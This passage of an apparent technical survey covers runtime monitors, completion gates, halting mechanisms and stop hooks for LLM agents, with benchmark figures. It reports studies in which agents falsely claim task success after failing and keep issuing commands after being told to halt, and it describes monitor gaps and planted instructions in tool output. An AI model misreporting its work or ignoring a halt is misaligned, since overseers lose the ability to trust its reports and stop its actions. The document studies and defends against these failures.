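| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% / 34.7% | 11.3% / 12.0% | 42.1% / 39.3% | 17.6% / 15.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% / 30.7% | 17.5% / 14.7% | 52.8% / 35.2% | 22.9% / 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% / 35.3% | 25.5% / 17.3% | 53.3% / 35.8% | 13.7% / 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% / 70.0% | 76.5% / 42.0% | 80.5% / 43.5% | 29.4% / 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% / 71.3% | 71.0% / 38.0% | 73.6% / 42.8% | 3.9% / 2.0% |

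With Agent-C, conformance was 100% and harm was 0% in every case. Agent-C blocks calls that break the encoded policy, so full conformance mostly confirms that the program works as designed. A run counts as harmful only if it breaks the policy, so zero harm follows from full conformance.

The utility figures are more informative than the conformance figures, because a monitor could achieve full conformance by blocking everything. Utility rose for all five models and more than doubled for the three Qwen models. Part of the gain comes from the definition of utility, which gives no credit to a run that completes the task but breaks a rule. The two stronger models gained between 1.5 and 4.8 percentage points. For Claude on the airline tasks, the gain was less than one task in 50.

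Kamath and colleagues also ran the Qwen models with AgentSpec, the language of triggers and predicates, and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls against the written policy. With Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, utility was 53.3% for Agent-C, 37.4% for AgentSpec and 9.6% for DynaGuard. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec scored slightly higher than Agent-C, 38.7% to 35.8%, but let through violations in about a fifth of the runs.

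Agent-C made the ordinary tasks slower. With Qwen3-32B, the average time rose 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds. Agent-C can control how open-weight models generate text, so with those it discards only the faulty tool call and continues from there. With commercial models, it has to resend the whole prompt. When the researchers used the resending method with Qwen3-8B, utility on the retail tasks fell from 42.1% to 36.5%, and the model processed about 31% more input per step.

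The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy text. With these rules, Qwen3-8B got the same conformance and utility as with the hand-written ones. But equal scores don't show that the rules are equivalent. In the paper's example, the hand-written rule lets the agent open a customer's profile only after identifying that customer, while the corresponding clause in the generated rule requires only that the agent has identified some customer.

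None of these experiments shows how well the check at the end works. The rules printed in the paper either require an earlier step or forbid a sequence of steps, so they are all prohibitions. A trace that hasn't permanently violated such a prohibition already satisfies it, so if every call has passed the solver, the ending will pass too. The paper also doesn't report how many sessions ended in `End_error`. A proper test would include obligations such as Rule B and count how often agents tried to stop before meeting them.

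### When an obligation becomes a prohibition

Some monitors have no check at the end and approximate an obligation with a rule that a prefix can break. *Agentproof* (2026), a tool for checking agent workflows, supports only prohibitions. It illustrates "b must eventually follow a" with an automaton that requires b to occur before a happens again. For the refund agent, this would mean that a notice must come before the *next* refund:

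| Session | Rule B | Notice before the next refund |
|---|---|---|
| verify, refund, notify | holds | holds |
| verify, refund | broken | holds |
| verify, refund, notify, refund | broken | holds |
| verify, refund, refund, notify | holds | broken |

The substitute never detects a missing notice after the last refund. Most customers probably ask for only one refund, and the substitute can't detect anything in a session with one refund. It also rejects two refunds followed by a single notice, which Rule B permits.

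The repair is simple because the automaton already has a state for "refund paid, notice missing". The developer only has to mark that state as non-accepting and have the monitor check the current state when the session ends.

### Sessions cut short

An agent may run out of money, time or permitted steps before it can finish. Suppose the refund agent reaches its limit after paying Alice but before notifying her. The trace is verify, refund, which breaks Rule B. The session is non-compliant because Alice has no notice, even though the agent might have sent it with one more step.

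A forced stop doesn't always make a session non-compliant, and non-compliant sessions can need very different responses:

| Events before the budget ran out | Last running verdict | Verdict on the session | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify | Rule C temporarily violated | non-compliant | the customer has no decision |
| verify, refund | Rule B temporarily violated | non-compliant | the customer has no notice |
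| refund, notify | Rule A permanently violated | non-compliant | the agent paid an unverified person |
| verify, refund, notify | all rules satisfied | complete | nothing, except perhaps a closing message |

Somebody can still do the missing step in the first two sessions, but no further step can repair the third. The record should therefore keep the last running verdict on each rule as well as the verdict on the session. When a session ends, the monitor of De Giacomo and colleagues changes a temporary violation into a permanent one, so its final verdict no longer distinguishes violations that can be repaired from those that can't. The record should also keep the combined verdict, because after a conflict the missing step may break another rule.

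The record should also include the reason the session stopped. Agent-C's formal model has no ending for an exhausted budget, because both of its endings begin with a message from the LLM. A harness that imposes a limit would need a third marker so that a developer reading the log could tell an agent that tried to stop too early from one that ran out of steps.

If the budget runs out during a tool call, the log may contain a refund request without a result. The monitor can still judge Rule A from the request alone, but for Rule C someone has to check the payment system to see whether the money moved.

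Finally, an incomplete log is different from an incomplete session. If the logging service fails while the agent keeps working, the trace is only a prefix of what happened, so the notice may exist even though the log doesn't show it. In that case, only the permanent verdicts are reliable, and a temporarily violated rule should count as undecided until someone recovers the missing events.

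## Requiring evidence before an agent may report completion

An agent may tell Alice that her refund has gone through when the payment system has no record of it. Rule C (the session reaches a decision) would catch this if it counts only confirmed refunds as decisions. Many harnesses have no such rule and pass the agent's closing message on to the user. Researchers have recently measured how often these messages are wrong, and several projects have built completion gates that require evidence before an agent can report completion.

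### How often agents report success after failing

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls a run a *false success* if the agent claims to have completed the task but the run fails the benchmark's own check. The larger of Advani's two data sets contains 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Of these, 1,730 failed. Advani searched the closing message of each failed run for claims such as "successfully" and admissions such as "unable", and counted the run as a false success if the message contained a claim and no admission. This gave 616 false successes, 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. A manual check of 200 labels matched the search results in 91.5% of cases. The count may include some runs in which the agent truthfully reported one action but left another part of the task undone.

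The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% in the airline tasks, 47% in the retail tasks and only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of things independently. That may make a false claim harder to sustain, but Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because no other domain in the benchmark works this way.

The second data set comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. The agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret its wording. The agent recorded success in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. This figure is weak evidence about current agents, because the models are of GPT-4o's generation. It also excludes 3,120 runs with no recorded status and two of the four agent designs, which record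 success whenever they finish.

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research paper, its code and a bare virtual machine, and asked them to get the software running. A hidden test then ran a short version of an experiment from the paper. Five models attempted 51 tasks each, and 181 of the 255 runs failed. In 102 of the failures, the agent ended the run itself instead of hitting a limit. It reported success in 60 of those runs and partial success in 32.

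Many of these agents had tested their work, but on the wrong target. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models with few trainable parameters. It installed AdaLoRA's own library, tried it on a toy model and reported success. The hidden test ran the paper's training script, which crashed because another library was missing. The agents' instructions asked only for a simple test, so they may not have known how much the setup had to support.

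*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and harness on controlling a simulated two-armed robot. Of 675 attempts, 491 failed. In 345 of the failures the agent never reported a result, nearly always because a limit on tool calls or time ended the attempt first. In the other 146, the agent falsely claimed success 74 times and correctly reported failure 72 times. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, claimed success in 3 of its 20 failures. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 failures with one harness and 11 of 41 with another.

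| Study | Failed runs | Falsely reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Advani, τ²-bench | 1,730 | 616 (36%) |
| Advani, AppWorld, recorded status only | 1,879 | 1,425 (76%) |
| Wang and colleagues, all failures | 181 | 60 (33%) |
| Wang and colleagues, ended by the agent | 102 | 60 (59%) |
| Lyu and colleagues, all failures | 491 | 74 (15%) |
| Lyu and colleagues, with a reported result | 146 | 74 (51%) |

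The percentages depend heavily on which failures a study counts. For instance, if a benchmark's limits cut off most failing agents, those agents have little chance to falsely report completion.

### How Evidence-Carrying Termination works

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes a gate called Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT). The agent must back each part of its final answer with recorded tool results, and an ordinary program decides whether the backing is good enough. The program compares three documents:

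- **The contract** lists the values that the answer must contain, called slots. For each slot it gives the permitted calculations, the people or things and the dates that the evidence must concern, the number of tool results required, and the tolerance for rounding. The agent does not write the contract during the run.
- **The ledger** holds receipts for the tool results. A receipt identifies the call, the tool and the place in the response where a value appears. It also records whether the call succeeded and what the value refers to. Hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, reveal later changes to the arguments, the response or the value.
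- **The certificate** is the agent's request to finish. For each slot, it gives a value, the receipts that support the value, and the calculation that leads from one to the other. It also carries a hash of the task description and a hash of the ledger.

The program then makes these checks:

1. **Binding.** The certificate must belong to this task, and its hashes must match the task description and the ledger as it now stands.
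2. **Coverage.** The certificate must fill every required slot and contain no forbidden extra ones.
3. **Evidence.** Every cited receipt must exist, belong to the task and record a successful, validated call.
4. **Scope.** The number of receipts must be right, and they must concern the right people, things and dates.
5. **Replay.** The contract must permit the calculation. The program repeats it on the cited values and must get the agent's answer, within the tolerance.

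If every check passes, the program returns COMPLETE. Otherwise it returns CONTINUE with a reason code. An error inside the program also leads to CONTINUE, so a crash cannot let an answer through.

Suppose a manager asks the refund agent how much it refunded in March on orders 1182 and 1190. The contract has one slot, the total. It permits only a sum and requires two receipts, one per order, both dated in March. The ledger contains three refunds:

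| Receipt | Order | Date | Amount | Call succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 1182 | 4 March | $40 | yes |
| r2 | 1190 | 19 March | $25 | yes |
| r3 | 1190 | 2 April | $15 | yes |

Two possible certificates fare as follows:

| Check | $65, the sum of r1 and r2 | $55, the sum of r1 and r3 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | passes | passes |
| Coverage | passes | passes |
| Evidence | passes | passes |
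| Scope | passes | fails, because r3 is from April |
| Replay | passes, because 40 + 25 = 65 | not reached |
| Decision | COMPLETE | CONTINUE |

The second certificate adds up correctly and cites a real refund on the right order, so a reader skimming the transcript could easily accept it. If the agent had claimed $75 based on r1 and r2, the scope check would have passed and the replay would have failed.

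ECT allows only a fixed set of calculations, including sums, differences, ratios, sorting, picking the largest few values, and reporting that no data exist. It therefore suits questions with definite answers. It can't check whether an essay's argument follows from its sources.

### Testing the gate on planted faults

Liu generated 48 questions about synthetic data and kept 36 for the final test. Each question had one clean version and eight faulty ones, which gave 288 faulty cases. ECT accepted none of the faulty cases and blocked none of the 36 clean ones. Liu mainly compared ECT with the core of an existing "termination critic", a component that decides whether an agent may stop. That core accepted 252 of the 288 faulty cases.

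That comparison sets a low bar. The critic accepted 252 faulty cases, seven of the eight faulty versions of every question, and a rule that simply believed the agent's completion signal accepted the same number. The critic has shortcuts that approve an answer without a language model reading the evidence, and every case in this test went through them. A language model that read the whole trace accepted only 56 faulty cases, but it also held back 18 of the 36 clean ones.

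The test also favours ECT because the planted faults match its checks. Liu acknowledges this. The match is plain when the faults stand beside the checks, together with what happened when Liu removed one check at a time:

| Planted fault | Matching check | Faulty cases accepted without that check (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| a required slot is missing | coverage | 36 |
| the evidence concerns another entity or date | scope | 12 |
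| a response reports an error although the call went through | evidence | 0 |
| the certificate cites a nonexistent receipt | evidence | 0 |
| the agent altered a value after retrieving it | replay | 36 |

The score of 0 out of 288 therefore mostly confirms that the program does what its design requires. The evidence checks may still be useful despite the zeros in the table, because another check can catch the same fault. For example, a certificate that cites an invented receipt may also lack the evidence its contract requires. No fault in the test targeted the list of permitted calculations, so the test doesn't show whether that check is needed.

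The second experiment is more informative because the agent could respond to a refusal. Liu started each of 24 new tasks from two points, one with all the evidence in place and one with a gap that the agent could still fill. Liu ran each task three times from each point with each of four methods for deciding when to stop, for 576 runs in total. The main analysis excludes two tasks that tested whether the ledger itself could be trusted, which leaves 66 runs per method from each starting point. Below, "controller" means the critic plus the program around it, which can attempt recovery once.

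| Method | Unsupported endings from an incomplete start (of 66) | Supported completions from both starts (of 132) | Complete starts held up (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| critic | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| language model reading the full trace | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| ECT | 0 | 97 | 0 |

ECT's rate of supported completions was 3.8 percentage points higher than the controller's, with a 95% interval from 0 to 9.1. This satisfies Liu's condition that ECT should not be more than 10 points worse, but it is weak evidence that ECT completes more tasks. If both methods completed all 66 runs that started with the evidence in place, as the figures imply, ECT completed 31 of the other 66 and the controller completed 26. The controller's remaining 40 runs ended with an unsupported answer, while ECT's remaining 35 ended with no accepted answer. The gate mostly turned false completions into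 unfinished tasks, which is an improvement if someone notices that the tasks are unfinished.

This experiment included three kinds of fault that the first did not. On those faults, ECT had no unsupported endings in 18 runs, while the controller had 6. The sample is small, and the new faults may still resemble what ECT looks for, since Liu describes them as contract faults.

ECT averaged 0.9 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the controller, and each run cost about a quarter of a cent more. All the tasks were synthetic, and a single model setup planned the agent's steps.

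### Goal-Autopilot's no-false-success theorem

With ECT, somebody has to write the contract. In *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026), a language model writes the equivalent before work starts by turning the user's goal into a sequence of states. Each state has a *gate*, which is a check that a computer can run, such as a test suite. The agent then works through the states. The system may report DONE only if the gate of every state on the path actually ran and passed. If a gate keeps failing, the run ends in STALL, which means the work is not finished.

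Deng proves that, under three assumptions, the system never reports a false success. For a state s, check(s) is the program that runs, g(s) is the condition it is supposed to establish, and G is the user's real goal.

- **A1, gate soundness:** if check(s) passes, then g(s) holds.
- **A2, floor enforcement:** the system reaches DONE only if check(s) ran and passed for every s on the path.
- **A3, plan coverage:** if g(s) holds for every s on the path, then G holds.

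The proof uses each assumption in turn. If the system reports DONE, then every check passed (by A2), so every condition holds (by A1), and so the goal holds (by A3). A check can still wrongly fail, which can cause a stall but not a false success.

A2 is a property of ordinary code, which a developer can test. A3 matters most, because it requires that a language model understood the goal. In an early test on seven tasks, a weak model turned a request for `hello.py` into a plan that checked for `hellopy.py`, and a request for a safe arithmetic evaluator into a plan for a function that adds two whole numbers. In three of the seven tasks, including these two, the agent passed every gate in a wrong plan and the system reported DONE.

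Deng responded by auditing the plan before work begins. A short script checks that file names, tests and required rejections mentioned in the goal also appear in the plan, and a language model then compares the two texts. The audit compares wording, so a plan can mention everything in the goal and still test it badly. In a pilot with 35 runs, the audit also stopped seven that would have produced correct work.

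The main experiment used 20 small programming tasks with hidden traps and 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects. Three models attempted each task five times under each of three systems. Two of the systems were Reflexion, which has an agent reflect on its failures and try again, and StateFlow, which guides an agent through a state machine but does not require executed checks before the agent reports success.

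| Outcome (of 1,050 runs per system) | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, reported done | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| wrong, reported done | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| correct, not reported done | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| stalled | 928 | 674 | 488 |

Deng's own table lists 85 correct completions for Goal-Autopilot, but the column would then add up to 1,055, and the paper's percentages imply 80.

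False reports fell from 25% of runs with StateFlow to 1% with Goal-Autopilot. But Goal-Autopilot also stalled 928 times, and in 866 of those cases the audit rejected the plan before the agent had done anything. On SWE-bench Lite, it solved no tasks in 750 runs. An agent that refuses nearly every job has few chances to report a false success. On the trap tasks, of which Goal-Autopilot solved about a quarter, it made 5 false reports in 300 runs against StateFlow's 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

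Goal-Autopilot has an audit that StateFlow lacks, and the audit caused most of the stops. Comparing the two systems therefore doesn't isolate the effect of executed gates, though Deng treats it as if it does. A fairer test would give both systems the same approved plans and compare their false reports.

The theorem also has a timing gap. Each check shows that a condition holds when the check runs, but the proof requires all the conditions to hold together at the end. If the agent fixes one file, passes that file's gate and then breaks the file while editing another, every gate has passed and the goal can still fail. Running all the gates again at the end would close most of this gap.

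### Evidence that can expire

*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that control devices. In one example, an agent must put an object into a cabinet and leave the cabinet closed. The agent opens the cabinet, and a sensor confirms this. If the door then falls shut, the earlier success stays in the record but no longer counts as support for the next step, so the agent has to open the door again.

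The system may accept a report of completion only if three conditions hold:

(every g in G is covered by P) and (U is empty) and (the terminal policy is satisfied)

G is the set of obligations, and P is the evidence that is still valid. U contains everything unresolved, such as an action whose outcome nobody has confirmed. The terminal policy excludes actions still in progress that could undo the result. An obligation can concern an event, such as sending a notice, or a final state, such as a cabinet being closed. In temporal logic on finite traces, F notify means that the notice is sent at some point, and G F closed means that the cabinet is closed at the end (G here is the operator "always", not the set of obligations).

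A device's acknowledgement of a command does not count as evidence. If the agent places the object and the sensor reading never arrives, the obligation stays in U. The agent may look again, but it may not repeat the action or report completion. In three simulated runs of this kind, the object was in fact in its container. The system blocked all four of the agents' attempts to repeat the action, and the agents eventually stopped without claiming success.

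Suppose a payment request times out, the agent can't find out whether the money moved, and the payment system doesn't recognise repeated requests. Li and colleagues prove that no controller can then guarantee all three of the following properties: it never reports a false completion, it never pays twice, and it always finishes eventually. If the first request went through, retrying pays twice, and if it failed, not retrying means the payment is never made. ADF-EA gives up the guarantee of finishing.

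Its completion theorem states that every accepted report satisfies the task's obligations. The proof goes through the session one step at a time and shows that P never contains false evidence, because only a qualified observation can add to it and expired facts drop out. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The contracts describe the task and the effects of actions correctly.
2. The accepted observations are true.
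3. The system notices in time when a fact stops holding.
4. Every action and every completion report passes through the system.
5. Meeting all the listed obligations amounts to achieving the goal.

The fifth is Goal-Autopilot's A3 in another form.

All the measurements come from simulations. In a task about leaving a room with a light, a door and a lock, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash falsely reported completion in 6 of 18 runs when it controlled the devices directly and in none of 18 with ADF-EA. It completed all nine feasible runs either way. GLM-5.3 falsely reported completion in 6 of 18 runs without ADF-EA and in none of 16 valid runs with it.

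The researchers also compared four methods under 17 scripted conditions, without a language model. ADF-EA completed all 14 tasks that could properly be completed, with adequate evidence each time. ToolGate, which checks conditions before and after each call, never accepted an unjustified completion either, but it completed only nine tasks. Direct control accepted five unjustified completions, two of them with the goal unmet. The conditions are variations on three tasks, and many test the situations ADF-EA's rules address. In a separate test on six new combinations of actions, ADF-EA could not start one because it required an action to make something true that was already true.

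### Checking the service itself

All of these gates can still depend on what a tool returned to the agent. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* instead uses a separate read-only program to check the service directly. The study used a live data service that spreads files across several storage sites, where a copy can take a while to arrive after the service accepts the request. Agents running on seven different models had 30 seconds to copy a file to a given site or delete it everywhere. The program checked every three seconds whether the copy or deletion had taken effect.

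Without a gate, 23 of 56 copies missed the deadline, and the agents reported 21 of those 23 as complete. In 20 of the 21 cases, the agent had checked something before reporting. Six agents saw that nothing had arrived and reported success anyway. Five assumed the file had arrived because the transfer job had been submitted successfully, and four mistook the folder's total size for the file's size. In most of the remaining cases, the file arrived late.

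The researchers then asked how other ways of accepting completion would have judged the same runs:

| Basis for accepting completion | Missed copies accepted (of 23) | Timely copies not accepted (of 33) | Missed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| successful calls and healthy components | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| an LLM judge reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
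| one look at the service when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

A single check at the right moment worked almost perfectly for copies but badly for deletions, so a developer who had tested it only on copies would have had no reason to doubt it.

With the gate in place, the researchers ran 112 copying tasks, half of them with an artificial delay longer than the deadline. The gate accepted 109 as complete, and the other three ended as unverified. It also accepted all 50 deletions. Later observations contradicted none of the accepted copies or deletions, though these samples are compatible with true error rates of up to 3.4% for copies and 7.1% for deletions. The later observations checked the same condition as the gate, so they could reveal that a copied file had since disappeared but not that the condition was badly chosen. For copies, the condition compares only the number of bytes, so a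 corrupted file of the right size would pass.

Many of the accepted tasks needed a second attempt or a longer wait, including 29 of the 56 copies without the artificial delay. The record still shows that the first attempt missed its deadline. For the two models with separate billing, the gate raised spending by 5% to 17%.

Telling the agents what the gate would check also helped, but it did not make their reports reliable. When the prompt included the exact target, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking, missed copies fell from 23 to 8 of 56. The agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

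### What a passed gate leaves open

ECT certifies that someone can reconstruct each required claim from the recorded trace, but not that the record is true. If the payment system returns "refund succeeded" and the bank later rejects the transfer, Alice doesn't get her money even though the receipt is genuine and shows the right amount. The hashes reveal changes to a record, but they are not signatures, so a faulty or malicious program that writes the ledger can produce a false but consistent one. Checking the service independently, where possible, reduces this risk. For a bank transfer, that may mean asking the bank a few days later.

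Like any specification, a contract can also omit a requirement, and the gate will not check for it. The problem remains when a language model writes the contract, as Goal-Autopilot's plan for `hellopy.py` shows. In a pilot for *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, a fixed prompt recovered the correct contract for all 112 goals, but the goals came from the study's own two templates. The paper treats requests in users' own words as a separate problem.

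A gate that checks only the final result also ignores the steps the agent took to reach it. It would accept a session that runs in the order refund, verify, notify, because by the end the customer is verified, the refund is confirmed and the notice is delivered. But this session breaks Rule A, since the agent issued the refund before verifying the customer.

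## Forced stops, refused stops and recovery

Refusing a single forbidden call doesn't help when danger builds up over several steps and blocking the last one would be too late. For such cases, *Pro2Guard* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) stops an agent when a violation becomes likely, before it happens.

### Halting on predicted risk

In their example, a household robot must never have a fork inside a running microwave. Until that happens, the running verdict on the rule is "temporarily satisfied", whether the fork is in the drawer or already in the microwave. Pro2Guard tells the two situations apart by estimating from past runs how likely a violation is:

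1. A developer collects traces from simulations or real use.
2. A program reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. Each combination of answers is a state.
3. The program counts how often each state followed each other state and turns the counts into probabilities. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Adding a small constant to the count of every possible transition keeps rare ones from getting a probability of zero.
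4. During a session, the monitor finds the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state from the current one. It intervenes if this exceeds a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.05, the monitor does nothing at the start, when the risk is 0.04. Once the fork is in the microwave, the risk rises to 0.34 and the monitor intervenes, two steps before the unsafe state.

The calculation is easy to follow for the refund agent. Suppose its chain has three states: *start* (the customer is unverified), *ready* (the agent has entered the payment details, but the customer is still unverified) and *unsafe* (the agent has paid an unverified customer). A session leaves the chain safely if the customer passes the identity check or the session ends without a refund. These invented counts show what happened next after 100 visits to each state:

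| From | To start | To ready | To unsafe | Left safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| ready | 50 | 0 | 38 | 12 |

Let s and r be the probabilities of ever reaching *unsafe* from *start* and from *ready*. Then:

s = 0.10r

r = 0.38 + 0.50s

The solution is r = 0.40 and s = 0.04. With a threshold of 0.05, the monitor would halt every session that reaches *ready*, including the 60% that would have ended safely. With a threshold of 0.5, it would never act before the refund. Prediction is a poor choice for this rule because refusing the unverified refund prevents every violation and interrupts no other session. Prediction makes more sense for a car, which needs time to brake.

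Wang, Sun and colleagues compared Pro2Guard with AgentSpec, the language of triggers and predicates, on simulated household tasks, many of them hazardous. The monitor ends the run in "stop" mode and prompts the language model to reconsider in "reflect" mode.

| Method | Runs that became unsafe | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| no monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
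| Pro2Guard, stop at 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Pro2Guard, stop at 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Pro2Guard, stop at 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Pro2Guard, reflect at 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at 0.1 prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but it also prevented most tasks from being completed. Stopping at 0.5 or 0.7 led to more unsafe outcomes and fewer completed tasks than AgentSpec. Reflect mode was safer than AgentSpec but completed fewer tasks. The paper's abstract reports 80.4% task completion for reflect mode, measured as a share of the completions achieved without a monitor (47.7 out of 59.4). Some of the lost completions may not have been worth keeping, because a run could complete its task and still become unsafe.

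In seven driving scenarios, a threshold of 0.3 predicted every violation, between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds ahead, while a threshold of 0.7 predicted only one. The result at 0.3 is weak evidence, because the scenarios were already known to produce violations and the paper gives no rate of false alarms on safe drives. That rate could be high. The three driving states the paper lists for the collision scenario all have a collision probability above 0.4, so a threshold of 0.3 would raise an alarm in each of them. In one of these states, the car is almost stationary with no priority traffic ahead.

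Computing the probability from scratch takes about 430 milliseconds per step. Storing the answer for each state in advance cuts this to 5 to 29 milliseconds. Each task or environment needs its own chain, so a company would have to collect new traces for each one.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns its model while the agent is running. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain result of that action. Koohestani's example is an agent that repairs software bugs. After each update to the model, a model checker computes the highest achievable probability of a fix and the lowest expected number of further cycles. If the expected number is very high, the agent may be going in circles, and the harness could end the run. Both figures assume that the agent always chooses the best action, so a poor forecast is a stronger reason to stop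 than a good one is to continue. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no measurements of how well its forecasts work.

### What a halt has to stop

Ending the agent loop doesn't necessarily end the agent's effects. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, lists what a harness should do when a person or a program halts a session:

| Still open when the halt arrives | What the harness should do | What can go wrong |
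|---|---|---|
| the next tool call or model request | start neither | a call slips through because the harness checks for a halt only once per step |
| a running tool | kill all its processes, or tell the model that they are still running | the command finishes after the log has recorded it as aborted |
| a request for approval | withdraw it | a person clicks "Allow" later, and the action runs |
| a wait before a retry | cancel it | the harness treats the halt as another failure |
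| helper agents | stop them and record who did so | they keep working for a session that has ended |

Joshi's own harness failed to stop tools that were already running. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in the harness's non-interactive mode, the model immediately received the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and took effect in all three trials. If the command had been a refund, the customer would have received the money even though the log showed the payment as aborted. The list comes mostly from building this one harness, so other harnesses may fail in other ways.

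The harness also has to describe the halt accurately to the model, in case someone resumes the session. If a halt closes a pending request for a supervisor's approval and the harness reports this as a denial, the resumed agent might tell Alice that the supervisor refused her refund. Joshi recommends different wording for an action that nobody refused, one that never ran and one that didn't finish. After a crash, the harness should mark a call without a result "outcome unknown, check before repeating", so that the resumed agent checks the payment system before paying Alice again. Alternatively, the harness can refuse to continue until a person has settled what happened.

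A halt can also leave things in a bad state. For example, the robot's fork stays in the microwave, or a customer gets no notice of a refund that has just gone through. In the Pro2Guard example, the robot recovers by taking the fork out, but Joshi's rule that no tool may start after a halt would forbid this. A company could keep that rule for the agent and have the harness run a clean-up step chosen in advance, such as sending the standard notice.

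### Whether agents obey a halt

Asking the agent to stop would be simpler. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested whether an agent would comply during a routine check of a server's disk space, memory and load. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operation had been halted and that automated agents must issue no further commands. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

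| Model | Where the notice appeared | Runs that mentioned it | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini, second experiment | command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second experiment | command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The OpenAI models ran about 2.5 more commands after the stop notice, which was roughly the rest of the task. When the notice was in the conversation, they typically finished the work and then mentioned that someone had asked them to stop.

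Ignoring a notice in command output isn't clearly a fault, because attackers plant instructions in such text and a well-defended agent should treat it as data. Runs that put the notice in the conversation are better evidence of disobedience. All three models are old, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

Munirathinam also tested an interceptor, a program in the harness that searches every tool result for the halt marker and ends the loop when it finds one. On a simulated task with six models, the interceptor stopped all 120 runs, because the model gets no further turn once the marker is found. Without it, the models stopped in 28 of 120 runs, and 20 of those 28 were Gemini's. However, anyone who can write the marker into a tool result can shut the agent down, so a halt from the operator should reach the harness through a channel that outside text can't enter.

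### Stop hooks in coding agents

A completion gate has the opposite task of keeping an agent at work. Coding agents implement this with a stop hook, a script that the harness runs at the end of each turn. Anthropic's documentation describes how it works in Claude Code:

1. The model finishes responding. The harness runs the script and gives it the model's last message and a list of work still running in the background.
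2. The script checks whatever its author chose, such as whether the tests pass. To refuse the stop, it returns `"decision": "block"` and a reason.
3. The harness gives the reason to the model as the explanation for why it should continue, and the loop restarts.

For the refund agent, the reason could be "Alice has not received notice of the refund on order 1182," which is more useful than telling the agent that it hasn't finished. A monitor can produce such a message from the temporarily violated rule.

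The stop hook doesn't run when a user interrupts the agent. An error from the model's provider triggers a separate hook instead, which can log the failure but can't send the agent back to work. A company that wants a verdict on every session therefore can't rely on the stop hook alone.

Codex and Cursor, another coding agent, have similar hooks. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Hooks Engine* that when a script blocks a stop, Codex continues the session with the script's reason appended. A forum poster explains in the thread *Let a `stop` hook run end-of-turn work* that Cursor's harness submits a new message as if the user had written it.

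Some products don't let hooks refuse every kind of stop. According to GitHub's *cli hooks reference*, a Copilot hook can send a helper agent back to work when it finishes, but a hook that runs at the end of the whole session can't prevent that ending. In Kiro's command-line agent, the exit code that blocks an action works only before a tool call. Snowflake's stop hook can add context or halt the session. CodeBuddy has a `/goal` command, which WorkBuddy's documentation describes as a wrapper around a stop hook. The command is convenient, but it leaves the decision to stop to a small language model, which judges whether the agent has met a condition the user typed.

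The makers set different limits on how often a hook can refuse:

| Product | Refusals allowed by default | What changes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 8 in a row | a setting can raise it, and any tool call resets the count |
| Cursor | 5 | the hook's author can set another number or remove the limit |
| Codex | no limit | the script can check whether it has already refused |

In mid-2025, Anthropic still left it to the script's author to check a flag "to prevent Claude Code from running indefinitely". The harness now ends the turn itself when the script tries to refuse a stop for the ninth time in a row. By contrast, the first version of Codex's hooks could refuse only once in a row, but Eternal's code change *stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics* then allowed them to "loop forever".

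Claude Code's limit catches an agent that keeps replying without doing anything, but the count resets whenever the agent calls a tool. An agent that tries a useless command after every refusal can therefore continue until it hits another limit, such as its budget. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, Cursor can load hooks written for Claude Code but sets no limit on them by default. A script that was safe in Claude Code may then loop endlessly in Cursor.

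### Why a refusal needs a limit

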